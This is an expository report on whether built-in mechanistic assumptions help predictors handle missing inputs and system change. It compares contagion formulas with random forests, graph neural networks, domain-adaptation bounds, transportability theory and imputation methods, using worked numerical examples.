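# Interpretable models and flexible learners when data are missing or the system changes

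## What are model-based predictors and flexible learners, and what counts as generalising?

A predictor takes known facts about a case and returns a guess, often a probability, about something unknown, such as whether a patient will recover or how high a river will be tomorrow. There are two broad ways to build one. A *model-based predictor* describes how the data arise, using a few parameters that the modeller fits to observations. A *flexible learner*, such as a random forest or a neural network, can take almost any form, which it learns from training examples. Both can do well on data that resemble the training data. Their performance can diverge when some inputs are missing or when someone applies the predictor to another network, population or place, and researchers disagree about why.

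This division is an old one in statistics. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) described one culture that writes down a random process that could have produced the data and estimates its parameters, and another that treats the process as unknown and looks for any algorithm that predicts well. Breiman, who favoured algorithms, put 98% of statisticians in the first culture. His "data models" are a wider class than model-based predictors, though, because they include ordinary linear regression. For example, a regression of professors' salaries on 25 measures of their work does not describe how a dean sets a salary. In *From Mechanistic Models to AI Synergy*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) define a mechanistic model as one whose variables, parameters and equations stand for processes that the modeller believes are at work, which is closer to what is meant here by a model-based predictor.

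### One case, predicted in two ways

Take a person who may or may not adopt a behaviour, such as installing an app, and suppose that the only input is how many of the person's contacts already have it. Andres, Ódor and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing mechanisms of social contagion from local network view*, describe the standard models. In *simple contagion*, each adopting contact has an independent chance β of passing the behaviour on in each time step. The person escapes one such contact with probability 1 − β and escapes all n of them with probability (1 − β)ⁿ, so the chance of adoption in that step is

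$$P(\text{adopt}) = 1-(1-\beta)^n.$$

The modeller fits one number, β, by choosing the value that makes the observed adoptions most probable. If β is 0.1, the formula gives an adoption probability of 10% for one adopting contact, 19% for two, 41% for five and 65% for ten, even if nobody in the data had more than two adopting contacts.

In *complex contagion*, a person needs reinforcement from several contacts before adopting. Andres and colleagues use a threshold model, in which a person adopts as soon as the fraction of contacts who have adopted exceeds a personal threshold φ. With ten contacts and φ = 0.5, five adopters have no effect and a sixth makes adoption certain. The simple-contagion formula cannot reproduce this jump for any value of β. Fitting it to people who behave this way is an example of *misspecification*, where the model's assumptions do not match the system.

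A flexible learner starts without either formula. It needs a table of past cases that includes the number of adopting contacts, any other inputs, and the outcome. With enough examples at each count, it can reproduce the smooth curve or the sudden jump.

A random forest does this with decision trees. One tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person has more than two adopting contacts, or whether the latest of them adopted within the past week. The algorithm picks questions that separate adopters from non-adopters in the training data, until each branch ends in a group of similar cases. For a new person, the tree predicts the most common outcome in the group where that person lands. To make a forest, the algorithm grows perhaps 50 or 100 trees, with some randomness in the data each tree gets or in the inputs available at each split, and takes a majority vote of their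 predictions. A forest can be much more accurate than a single tree; in Breiman's test on recognising letters, the error fell from 12.4% to 3.4%. But a person can hardly trace a vote among a hundred trees, and Breiman graded forests F for interpretability, compared with A+ for single trees.

A *graph neural network* (GNN) takes the network itself as input. As Ayday, Sabanayagam and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Different Statistical Perspectives for Understanding Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks*, set out, each node (here, each person) starts with a list of numbers, such as 1 for adopters and 0 for everyone else. A layer then computes a new list for every node from its own numbers and those of its neighbours. In the common "graph convolutional" version the step is

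$$H^{(\ell+1)}=\sigma\left(S\,H^{(\ell)}\,W_\ell\right),$$

where H holds the numbers for all nodes, S averages over each node and its neighbours, W is a table of weights fitted in training, and σ is a simple non-linear function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers by zero. All nodes share the same weights. After two layers a person's numbers also depend on the contacts of contacts. A last step turns them into a prediction for that person or, after pooling over all nodes, for the whole network.

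GNNs also build in assumptions. Suppose one non-adopter has five contacts, two of whom have adopted, and another has eleven contacts, four of whom have adopted. Averaging over each person and their contacts gives 2/6 and 4/12, which are equal, so a single averaging layer with no other input makes the same prediction for both. Under simple contagion with β = 0.1, their chances of adopting are 19% and 34%. A layer that adds up the neighbours would distinguish them. Averaging suits thresholds and adding suits simple contagion, so the designer must choose between them before training. Huang and colleagues place GNNs between the extremes because the graph restricts which variables can influence each other but imposes no quantitative law. *Hybrid models*, which combine explicit equations with learned parts, are further along the same scale.

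### Readable, small and correct

A predictor can be interpretable, simple or right about the mechanism without being the other two. People often praise model-based predictors for all three as if they were one virtue.

Interpretability has no agreed definition. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it domain-specific and writes that an interpretable model's form is usually constrained so that it is useful to someone or obeys known structure in the domain. These are two different properties. In the narrower sense, a predictor is *interpretable* if a person can follow how its inputs lead to its prediction, even if the rule it uses has nothing to do with how the world works.

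The best-known example is a joke from *Stupid Data Miner Tricks* (Leinweber, 1995), which searched a United Nations database for anything that tracked the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, over about ten years. Butter production in Bangladesh "explained" 75% of the index's variation. Adding American butter and cheese raised the figure to 95%, and adding the sheep populations of the two countries raised it to 99%. The resulting linear rule is easy to read and has only a handful of coefficients, but Leinweber calls it "utterly useless for anything outside the fitted period". His more serious point is that a rule built from interest rates and economic growth might fit equally well and sound far more sensible, yet be no more useful.

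Even a careful search may not find the equation closest to the mechanism. Breiman considers a linear regression that may use any five of 30 candidate inputs. Of the roughly 140,000 possible equations, typically many have an error within 1% of the best, and each gives a different picture of which inputs matter. All are readable and equally small, so readability and size don't help identify the one closest to the mechanism, if any of them is close.

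A model can also have many parameters and still have the right structure. Andres and colleagues allow each person a separate susceptibility βᵢ, which gives a thousand parameters on a network of a thousand people, but the structure is still exactly right if the behaviour does spread by simple contagion. The predictions of such a model can be hard to read from its rules. The rule for one person fits on a line, but the chance that somebody four steps from the first adopter has the app by week ten depends on every route through the network and the timing along each, so in practice one has to simulate it.

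A model-based predictor that beats a random forest often has all three properties. In that case, the win alone gives no evidence about which of them was responsible.

### New cases and new systems

In the theory of machine learning, to generalise means to do well on fresh cases from the same source. Ayday and colleagues give the usual definition: the *generalisation error* of a predictor f is its average loss,

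$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\text{loss}(y,f(x))\big],$$

over new pairs of input x and outcome y from the distribution D that also produced the training data. One estimates it by holding back some cases during training and testing on them. Breiman points out that the theory rests on a single assumption about the data, namely that all cases are independent draws from one unknown distribution. A low error on held-out people from one contact network is therefore good evidence about other people in that network. It is no guarantee for a different one.

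A *system* is whatever produces the data, such as one contact network, one pool of experimental subjects or one river basin. *Transfer* means using a predictor fitted on one system to predict another without refitting it. Re-estimating β from a few weeks of data on the new network is adaptation, which is easier. Testing on new networks is not necessarily a demanding test of transfer, because in the standard theory of GNNs for whole-graph prediction the new graphs come from the same distribution as the old ones.

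The usual label for the harder tests, "out of distribution", also lumps several tasks together. Stańczak and Niazi (2026) make this complaint in *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells* about models that predict how cells respond to drugs or genetic changes. Predicting the effect of an unfamiliar intervention in a familiar type of cell is a different problem from predicting the effect of a familiar intervention in a new type of cell. For contagion, the equivalent tasks are predicting how a new app spreads on the old network and how the old app spreads on a new network. If a model does well on one task and fails on the other, a pooled score can hide the failure.

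What can differ between two systems? The joint distribution of inputs and outcomes splits into two factors, P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x). Under *covariate shift* the inputs P(x) change while the rule P(y | x) stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) has the example of a classifier of cats and dogs whose training images are photographs and whose test images are cartoons. In the running case, people on the second network might have more adopting contacts while β stays at 0.1. Under *mechanism shift* the rule itself changes: the app now costs money, and β drops to 0.03. (Other names are concept shift and Y|X-shift. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) uses "mechanism" more broadly and traces every change of distribution to a change in at least one mechanism, including those that generate the inputs.)

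Whether a change is a covariate shift or a mechanism shift can depend on which variables were measured. Suppose close friends pass the app on with probability 0.2 and acquaintances with probability 0.05, on every network. On a network where 80% of contacts are close friends, an average contact has a 17% chance of passing it on; where only 20% are, the chance is 8%. Somebody who records closeness sees a covariate shift between the two networks, while somebody who only counts contacts sees a mechanism shift, because the chance per contact has changed. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, argue that missing variables of this kind make mechanism shifts common in tables of social and economic data, whereas shifts in image recognition are mostly in the inputs.

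The other difficulty arises when the new inputs lie outside the old range. If nobody on the first network had more than four adopting contacts and everybody on the second has at least six, data from the first network contain no information about the rule at six, so a predictor's answer there comes from its assumptions. Chen and Xia (2026) prove more generally, in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, that when the ranges do not match, the usual measure of how much the rule has changed can take arbitrary values, and no sample can determine its value. They substitute a measure that compares nearby points in the two systems.

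### Kinds of missing information

Inputs can also be missing within a single system. *Active Feature Acquisition With Incomplete Training Data* (2026) restates the standard classification, which comes from the statistician Donald Rubin. Values are *missing completely at random* if their absence is unrelated to the case, as when a server loses one record in ten. They are *missing at random* (a confusing name) if their absence may depend on the available values but not on the missing ones, as when older people leave the question about contacts blank more often and everyone's age is recorded. They are *missing not at random* if their absence depends on the missing values, as when people conceal an adoption out of embarrassment.

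A model-based predictor can handle missing data directly by *marginalising*, which means averaging the prediction over the possible missing values, weighted by their probability. Suppose two of a person's contacts have adopted and two more have unknown status, each with a 30% chance of being an adopter. With β = 0.1, the prediction is 19%, 27% or 34% if none, one or both of the unknown contacts have adopted. These cases have probabilities 0.49, 0.42 and 0.09, so the weighted average is about 24%. Counting the unknown contacts as non-adopters would give 19%.

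*When Pattern-by-Pattern Works* (2025) studies a different approach, which is to fit a separate predictor for each combination of missing inputs. Ten inputs allow 1,024 combinations. *Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) distinguishes two quantities a predictor might be meant to estimate. One is the probability of the outcome given only the observed values, and the other is the probability given those values and the fact that the others are missing. The two can differ when the fact that a value is missing helps predict the outcome, for instance if people who refuse to list their contacts are also slow to install apps.

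On a network, "missing data" can include node states or links. With *missing node states*, the map of who knows whom is complete, but some people's adoption status is unknown, as in the calculation above. With *missing links*, the statuses may be known, but the map is not. Links are usually harder to collect. *Distinguishing simple and complex contagion processes on networks* (2023) notes that measuring a full contact network is much more demanding than learning local facts about its members. Links can sometimes be inferred from who adopted when, but how well this works depends on the contagion. In simulations in *Reconstructing networks from simple and complex contagions* (2024), simple contagion gave better reconstructions when each case caused roughly two to six others early on. At higher rates, complex contagion gave better ones, because simple contagion soon infected nearly everyone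 and the record then contained little information.

The remaining gap is *unknown parameters*, where the predictor has the map and the statuses but not β or φ. Andres and colleagues begin with experiments in which the classifier has the true parameters, and they acknowledge that no practical application provides them. A result for a model-based predictor with known parameters is an upper limit on its performance, and it is little help in judging how the predictor compares with a flexible learner when both must learn from the same data.

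### The claim and its rival

This report examines the claim that built-in assumptions about how a system works help a predictor stay accurate when information is missing or the system changes. Stańczak and Niazi describe a version of this claim as "widely assumed" in cell biology. The rival claim is that training on a broad range of data can have the same effect. On this view, a learner fails on a new network because it was trained on only one, and after training on enough networks, or enough other relevant data, it doesn't need equations from its designer.

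Zeng and colleagues supply some evidence for the rival. They wrote rows of American census data out as sentences, used a language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers (an *embedding*), and trained a small neural network on those lists in one state to predict outcomes in another. They tested 7,650 such transfers across three tasks, and counted only those in which one method won by more than 1%. The embedding method beat the methods that used the raw table in 85% of these for income, 78% for whether people had moved house, and 45% for public health insurance. Further training on 32 labelled cases from the new state raised the shares to 86%, 86% and 56%. Broad pretraining therefore helped, but more on some tasks than others. The language model was small by the standards of 2026, and a larger one might do better. But none of the competing methods had a mechanism built in, so the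 study compares broad data with narrow data, not with models built on equations.

The record in cell biology is also mixed. Stańczak and Niazi cite a comparison by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues in which five pretrained models and two other deep networks failed to beat very simple baselines, including one that predicted no change. They also cite a later model, STATE, which beat simple baselines in unfamiliar cell types after training on large collections of data, with the largest gains where those data were most diverse. They argue that a fair test of the original claim would compare a model with biological equations to one of the same size without them, using the same training data, tuning and amount of computing, and would include a control version with its biological wiring scrambled. They found no study that had done all of this.

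## Why can built-in assumptions help when the system changes?

Built-in assumptions help when they lead to correct predictions for cases the training data do not cover. A small contagion example shows how this works and how it can fail.

### The same data, extended in different ways

Suppose again that an app spreads by simple contagion with β = 0.1. The chance that someone with n adopting contacts adopts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.34 for n = 4 and 0.88 for n = 20. Nobody on the training network has more than four adopting contacts, but some people on the test network have twenty.

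With plenty of data on people with one to four adopting contacts, a modeller who assumes this formula will estimate β at close to 0.1 and predict close to 0.88 for n = 20. Small errors in the estimate change the prediction only slightly. An estimate of 0.09 would give 0.85, and 0.11 would give 0.90.

A decision tree can report the share of adopters in each of its final groups. If the last question on the relevant branch is something like "more than three adopting contacts?", a person with twenty lands in the same group as people with four and gets the same prediction, about 0.34. A forest of such trees has the same problem. As *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (2026) explains, any case beyond the training range falls into a tree's outermost group, so the model returns the value it learned for that group.

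Boosted trees, which add up many small trees, have no exact ceiling of this kind, but *Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate* (2026) found that in practice they return roughly the largest value they fitted. When forecasting a total far larger than any single training series, they were 30 to 50 times too low. In the telecoms study *Adaptive Alarm Threshold Prediction in 4G Mobile Networks* (2026), one input reached 15.3 on the most stressful day in the test set, against a training maximum of 7.5, and boosted trees scored an R² of −12 on one target and −113 on another. (A perfect predictor scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.) On other targets they were the best model in the study.

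The line is flat beyond the data because the model gives each group a constant value, but a designer can choose something else. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) puts a small statistical model in each group, so that predictions can follow a local trend and become less certain far from the data. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves, under a simplified theory of training, that the predictions of ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, soon become straight lines outside the training range. Experiments with networks of various depths and widths showed the same pattern.

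Extending a straight line through the true values at n = 3 and n = 4 in the contagion data gives 1.51 at n = 20, which is not a probability. If the network's last step is the usual conversion from log-odds to a probability, the line runs through the log-odds instead and gives 0.99. If the designer has the network predict the logarithm of the chance of *not* adopting, the true curve is a straight line, n log 0.9, so extending it gives the correct probability of adopting, 0.88. This last network is as flexible as the others, but it succeeds because its designer chose a scale on which simple contagion is linear, which is close to building in the formula.

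Suppose instead that people adopt only when six or more of their contacts have. The training network then contains no adoptions, so the best-fitting β is 0. Both the formula and the tree predict that nobody with twenty adopting contacts will adopt, when in fact everybody does. The usual measure of uncertainty doesn't reveal the mistake. If 1,000 exposures to an adopting contact led to no adoption, the 95% upper limit on β is about 0.003, which puts the chance of adoption at n = 20 at no more than 6%. Even a modeller who correctly assumed a threshold couldn't tell what it was, because every threshold from five upwards fits the training data equally well.

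### A bound on the error in a new system

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a general limit on how badly a predictor can do in a new system. They consider yes-or-no predictions and a set H of candidate rules. For any rule h in H, with S for the old system (the "source") and T for the new one (the "target"),

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}(D_S,D_T)+\lambda .$$

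Here ε_T(h) and ε_S(h) are the rule's error rates in the two systems. A high source error means that ordinary training has already failed.

The divergence d compares the inputs of the old system, D_S, with those of the new one, D_T, using the rules in H. Any two rules disagree with each other on some fraction of the old inputs and some fraction of the new ones. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two fractions over all pairs of rules. It is large if two rules usually agree on the old inputs but often disagree on the new ones. Estimating it doesn't require any outcomes from the new system.

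The last term, λ, is the sum of h*'s error rates in the two systems, where h* is the rule in H that makes this sum smallest. If λ is large, no rule in H does well in both systems, so training on the old system is unlikely to produce a good rule for the new one.

The proof takes three steps. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree in the new system. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement in the old system plus half the divergence. And their disagreement in the old system is at most the sum of their errors there. Adding these up gives the bound. (When one estimates the divergence from a sample, the bound also needs a term for sampling error.)

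Removing rules from H leaves fewer pairs of rules that might disagree, so the divergence can only fall or stay the same. It also leaves fewer candidates for h*, so λ can only rise or stay the same. Suppose people on the old network have one, two, three or four adopting contacts, equally often, and everyone on the new network has twenty. A narrow set contains two rules, "adopts at three or more" and "adopts at four or more". A wide set contains every possible rule. The table gives the bound when the truth is "three or more" and when people adopt at three to ten adopting contacts but find the app too common above ten. Training picks "three or more" from the narrow set, and the learner for the wide set is a decision tree.

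| True rule | Set of rules | Source error | Half the divergence | λ | Bound | Actual error at n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more | Narrow | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Three or more | Wide | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Three to ten | Narrow | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Three to ten | Wide | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the first case, the narrow set has a much smaller error bound than the wide set (0.25 against 1), but both predictors are perfect. The wide set's bound is 1 because the set includes a rule that fits the old network and is wrong at twenty. The tree doesn't use that rule. It predicts "adopts" beyond its last group as well, which happens to be correct. The actual error can be anywhere below the bound, so a smaller upper limit for one class of models does not prove that it will predict better. The bound does establish that a small divergence and a small λ together are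 enough for transfer.

However, λ is hard to check. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that measuring it usually takes some known outcomes from the new system, which people who need transfer tend to lack. Ignoring λ isn't safe either. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) constructs a case in which source error and divergence are both small but the target error is large. Randomness in the outcomes also adds to λ. If the true mechanism is simple contagion with β = 0.1, the best yes-or-no rule on these two networks is wrong 23% of the time on the old one and 12% on the new one, so λ is 0.35 even for someone who knows the mechanism exactly.

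### Changing the network and keeping the rule

The bound treats a predictor as a single object. A model-based predictor has parts, and that gives it another possible advantage. For simple contagion on a network, the chance that person i adopts is

$$p_i = 1-(1-\beta)^{\sum_j A_{ij}x_j},$$

where A_ij is 1 if i and j are in contact and x_j is 1 if j has adopted. The network enters as an input, A, and the rule for passing the app on enters as a parameter, β. This is *modularity*: one can put in the map of another network and leave β alone, or change β for a less attractive app and keep the map.

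A learner trained on one network can mix the two up. Suppose half of everyone's contacts have adopted the app and the learner uses the total number of contacts as its input. It will correctly learn that people with ten contacts, five of whom have the app, adopt with probability 0.41. On a network where only a fifth of everyone's contacts have adopted, the right figure is 0.19, but the learner still predicts 0.41 because its rule combines how contagion works with how far the app had spread in the first network. Flexible learners need not have this flaw. In a graph neural network, one can also replace the map and keep the weights, so modularity alone does not distinguish it from the equation above.

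Modularity is also an assumption, and it can be false. Suppose everyone on the training network has four contacts, everyone on the test network has twenty, and people divide a fixed amount of time among their contacts. Then the chance per contact might drop from 0.1 to 0.02. A person whose twenty contacts have all adopted now adopts with probability 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 0.33. The formula with its old β predicts 0.88, while the tree, which doesn't model contagion, is nearly right at 0.34.

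The theory of causation starts from modularity. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) describe a system as a set of functions, one for each variable, and assume that each function stays the same unless something intervenes on it directly. A change of system then alters some functions and leaves the others intact. This helps only if one knows where the change is, and *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) sets the same condition for using modularity to generalise.

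### When is a result transportable?

Pearl and Bareinboim's example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose result someone wants to apply in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect of treatment at each age is the same in both cities, the answer is

$$P^*(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y\mid do(x),z)\,P^*(z).$$

The asterisk marks New York, z is age, and do(x) means that the experimenter sets the treatment instead of letting people choose it. Suppose 80% of younger patients and 50% of older patients recover when treated. If 30% of people in Los Angeles are older, 71% of treated patients recover there. If 60% of people in New York are older, 62% recover there.

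Now suppose the trial recorded language proficiency, which varies with age but has no effect on recovery, instead of age itself. If proficiency differs between the cities only because New Yorkers learn earlier, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, at 71%. If it differs because New Yorkers are older, the result needs adjusting. Both explanations can fit the same recorded data. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that judging whether a result carries over requires causal knowledge, which statistics on the recorded variables cannot replace.

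A *selection diagram* records this knowledge as a graph of causes and effects, with an extra arrow into every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. Leaving out an extra arrow assumes that the variable's mechanism is the same in both. A causal effect is *transportable* if every model that fits both the diagram and the available data gives the same value for it. If every variable has an extra arrow, the populations may have no mechanism in common, so the old experiment doesn't help estimate the effect in the new population.

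For the app, the corresponding calculation keeps the chance of adoption at each n and replaces the frequencies of n with those of the new network. It needs a chance for every n in the new network, including n = 20, where nobody has observed it. Assuming that the rule is unchanged does not supply this missing value. The formula 1 − (1 − β)ⁿ does, because it also specifies the rule's shape. The extrapolation example therefore relied on two separate assumptions, that the rule stays the same and that it has this shape.

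*Invariant causal prediction* uses data from several systems to try to find which parts stay the same. It searches for a set of inputs whose relation to the outcome is stable across these training environments. In *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, Patel (2026) shows that if no environment alters the outcome's own mechanism, the outcome's direct causes always form a stable set, but so does any larger set that adds only variables the outcome does not affect. If the environments also differ in the right ways, the direct causes are the smallest stable set. Patel notes that invariance has meaning only where the environments overlap. Ten networks on which n never exceeds four could agree perfectly and still give no information about n = 20. Stability is also hard to test. In two natural designs, tests designed to reject a truly stable set 5% of the time rejected it 49% and 100% of the time.

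Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, cite standard benchmarks on which methods for generalising to new domains do not consistently beat ordinary training, and they blame this partly on assumptions that don't match the tasks. Their own method assumes that the mechanism producing the outcome stays the same across systems, but lets unobserved causes vary. The training data then only narrow the best prediction for the new system to a range, so the method chooses the predictor with the best worst-case performance. On images of digits whose colours predict the label one way in training and the opposite way in testing, it was right 76% of the time, while ordinary training and five other methods fell to about 10%. The method was built for this kind of change. On more realistic images, where the assumption holds only approximately, it was competitive with the others.

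### Rowan's argument that generalisation cannot be learned

*From Inverse Problems to Neural Operators* (Rowan, 2026) makes a much stronger claim for built-in assumptions. It covers physical systems, with inputs such as forces or heat sources and outputs such as displacement or temperature.

1. The system obeys a differential equation.
2. That equation is simple. It has few terms and no non-linear functions nested inside one another.
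3. A model generalises if its error stays within a chosen tolerance, over a chosen region outside the training inputs.
4. It can do so only if its parameters are *identifiable*, meaning that one setting fits the training data best.
5. It also needs the right *model class*: some setting of its parameters must reproduce the true map from inputs to outputs exactly.

Rowan concludes that generalisation is "hard-coded, it cannot be learned", however much data one has. He illustrates this with the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes a substance that spreads out and separates into two phases. Two methods recovered the true behaviour outside the training region. One fitted the two parameters of the known equation, and the other, SINDy, selected terms from nine candidates that included the right ones. Two other methods matched the data inside the region but went wrong outside it. One replaced the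 equation's terms with a neural network and solved the resulting equation, and the other, a *neural operator*, used a network to map inputs directly to outputs.

The first two premises are reasonable for heat flow or elasticity, where modellers can start from conservation laws. Rowan calls it an empirical fact that the true equations are simple, but grants that the equations in use may be simple partly for convenience. Modellers have no comparable laws for how people decide whether to install an app. The illustration can't test these premises, because Rowan generated the data from a simple equation.

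The third and fifth premises are in tension, because if some error is acceptable, a model of the wrong class may be good enough. The straight line in log-odds gave 0.99 at n = 20, where the truth was 0.88. With a tolerance of 0.15, it generalises to that point, although no setting of it reproduces simple contagion. Rowan, who says it is unclear how to prove the claim, replies that a wrong class would need extraordinary luck. That is fair for this example, since nothing in the data for n ≤ 4 favoured log-odds over a curve that levels off at 0.5. But the equations engineers use are approximations too, and most of them would also fail to generalise if only an exact match counted. They work because they are close enough over the range that matters, and how close they need to be must be worked out case by case.

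The fifth premise does not rule out all neural networks. A ReLU network can represent a straight line exactly, so it contains the right class for a system with a linear response. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* gives reasons to expect it to extrapolate well on such a system. Adding more of the right kind of structure also does not always help. In Rowan's own illustration, the neural operator did better outside the training region than the network that had to solve an equation.

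SINDy is a partial exception to "cannot be learned", because the modeller supplies the candidate terms and the equation's final terms are selected using the data. Rowan also defines extrapolation relative to the training inputs, so a learner that has seen networks with up to twenty adopting contacts is no longer extrapolating at twenty. Under this argument, broad training data could still replace built-in equations, but only if the data include cases like the new one. Rowan accepts this condition for large pretrained "foundation models" of physical systems, and considers it impossible for them to generalise beyond their training data unless they formulate and solve the governing equation.

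### Models that agree on the data and disagree beyond it

The fourth premise has the best support. Rowan trained ten neural networks on the same noiseless data from different random starting points. For each of three sizes of training range, the networks agreed inside the range and tended to differ outside it. McCormick (2026) reports a larger simulation in *Position*, a paper on using machine learning for scientific discovery. The simulation has 20 inputs, but the outcome is just sin(x₁) + 0.1x₂ plus a little noise. Input x₂ is nearly a copy of x₁, twelve others depend on x₁, and six are pure noise.

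McCormick trained ten neural networks, eight random forests and four sets of boosted trees on the same 2,000 cases, changing only the random seed within each type. On 1,000 new cases from the same source, all 22 models had mean squared errors of about 0.003 to 0.005, close to the 0.0025 that noise alone would cause. McCormick then varied x₂ from −3 to 3 while holding everything else fixed. Over that range, the true outcome rises linearly by 0.6, but the models' predictions differed markedly from the true outcome and from one another.

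Most of those values of x₂ were within the range seen in training, but their combinations with x₁ were new, because x₂ was always close to x₁ in the training data. Checking each input separately against its training range would miss this. A contagion model could have the same problem on a network where popular people have few contacts who have adopted, if popular people in the training data always had many.

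McCormick also proves a general version. If a function fits the data, adding a small bump somewhere the data never reach produces another function that fits exactly as well but gives a different answer at the bump. When the class of models allows such bumps, no amount of data of the same kind can show which function is right. On the training network, "adopts at six or more" and "never adopts" produce identical records, so however long the record, any method that must choose between them will be wrong at least half the time under one of the two rules.

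McCormick uses the term *identifying structure* for what is needed to settle such questions: restrictions on the mechanism, restrictions on how the measurements arise from it, and data collected so that rival explanations lead to different predictions. McCormick counts a preference for the simplest explanation as another assumption and asks researchers to declare it. Identifying structure is broader than Rowan's requirement because well-chosen data can supply part of it.

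McCormick's main example is Gregor Mendel's experiments with peas. In a simulation, McCormick trained 60 neural networks on the offspring of round-yellow plants crossed with each other, then had them predict the offspring of a particular cross between a round-yellow and a wrinkled-green plant. Under Mendel's laws, all four combinations of shape and colour are equally likely, but the networks on average gave nearly half the probability to round-yellow. McCormick then trained networks on data from several kinds of cross, with a label for each kind, and their average predictions were between 24% and 26% for every combination. Disagreement among the networks with close to the best test scores fell by about two-thirds. Mendel's laws were not built into these networks, but their new training data included the cross whose offspring they were predicting.

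## Why does missing information harm some predictors more than others?

When an input is missing, it matters whether the predictor also models the inputs themselves. A *joint probability model* assigns a probability to every combination of inputs and outcome, so it implies a prediction from any subset of the inputs. A function fitted only to complete cases has no defined prediction when an input is missing.

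### One report out of two

Suppose a machine has a fault half the time, and two sensors report on it. One is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, and their errors are independent. Today only the less accurate sensor's report arrives, and it indicates a fault.

Had both arrived, the probability of a fault would be 0.931 with a positive strong report and 0.143 with a negative one. Given the positive weak report, the chance that the strong one would have been positive is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.58. Marginalising over the missing report gives

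$$P(\text{fault}\mid \text{weak}=1)=0.58\times 0.931+0.42\times 0.143=0.60.$$

Because the errors are independent, leaving the strong report out of the calculation gives the same answer.

Now take a logistic classifier, which adds up a weight for each report on the log-odds scale. With enough complete cases and reports coded as 1 for positive and 0 for negative, it learns

$$\text{log-odds}=-2.60+4.39\,S+0.81\,W,$$

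which matches the joint model exactly whenever both reports arrive. Without a value for the strong report S, the formula can't be evaluated. If the software fills the gap with 0, the prediction is 0.14, as if the strong report had come back negative. Had the designer coded the reports as −1 and +1, a 0 would have been neutral and the same classifier would have given 0.60.

A better guess at the missing value doesn't always help. Filling in the overall average of S, 0.5, also happens to give 0.60. The best estimate given the positive weak report is 0.58. Filling that in gives 0.68, because the weak report counts twice, once directly and once through the filled-in value.

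The learner can avoid all this if its training includes cases where the strong report is hidden at random and marked as missing. Among the marked cases with a positive weak report, 60% have a fault, so the learner predicts 0.60 without a model of the reports. The mark is essential because without it the learner can't tell gaps from real negatives. If half the strong reports become unmarked zeros, its best prediction for both is 0.46, when the right predictions are 0.60 for gaps and 0.14 for real negatives.

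### Marginalising needs a model of the inputs

A flexible learner, such as a random forest, can also marginalise if it is given the distribution of the missing inputs. This means drawing plausible values for the missing inputs given the available ones, then averaging the learner's predictions. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (Josse, Prost and colleagues, 2019) proves that doing this with the best possible predictor for complete data gives the best possible predictor for incomplete data, provided that the gaps depend only on inputs that are always available.

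Conversely, a predictor with the correct mechanism still needs a good estimate of the missing information. The formula for simple contagion gives the chance of adoption for a known number of adopting contacts, but not the chance that an unknown contact has adopted. The earlier calculation, with two known adopters and two unknown contacts, used a 30% chance for each unknown contact and gave a prediction of 24%. The prediction would have been 21% with a 10% chance and 28% with a 60% chance.

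Averaging can also require a lot of computation, because twenty unknown contacts have over a million combinations of states. If the states are independent, the combinations don't have to be summed one by one, because each unknown contact multiplies the chance of escaping adoption by 1 − 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.97. In a partly observed outbreak, or for a contagion classifier with hidden nodes, the states depend on one another through the network, and there is usually no such shortcut.

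### Filling in the gaps and training on the result

Values can be missing from d inputs in 2ᵈ patterns, and each pattern may need its own prediction rule. A joint model derives all these rules from one set of parameters, whereas a flexible learner needs a way to share what it learns between patterns.

The usual method is *imputation*, which fills each gap with an estimate so that an ordinary predictor can be used. Josse and colleagues show why it matters whether gaps are filled in the training data or only at prediction time. Suppose x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the outcome is x² plus noise, and half the values of x are deleted at random. A predictor trained on complete cases and given the average, 0.5, for a missing x returns 1/4, but the right answer is the average of x², 1/3. If 0.5 also fills the gaps in the training data, a flexible enough learner can treat exactly 0.5 as a code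 for "missing" and return 1/3.

*What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues, 2021) extends this to any number of incomplete inputs and any reason for the gaps. For almost every way of filling in the missing values, a sufficiently powerful learner trained on the filled-in data approaches the best possible prediction as the data grow. This happens because all cases with the same inputs missing, once filled in, lie on one surface in the space of inputs, and the surfaces for different patterns of missing inputs barely overlap. The learner can therefore in effect recover the pattern and fit a separate rule to each.

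That guarantee assumes unlimited data. With limited data, the function is hard to learn because the right prediction can jump between nearly identical cases. In the example, the right prediction is 1/4 when the value 0.5 was observed and 1/3 when it was filled in. Le Morvan and colleagues prove that such jumps generally remain even when each missing value is replaced with the best possible estimate.

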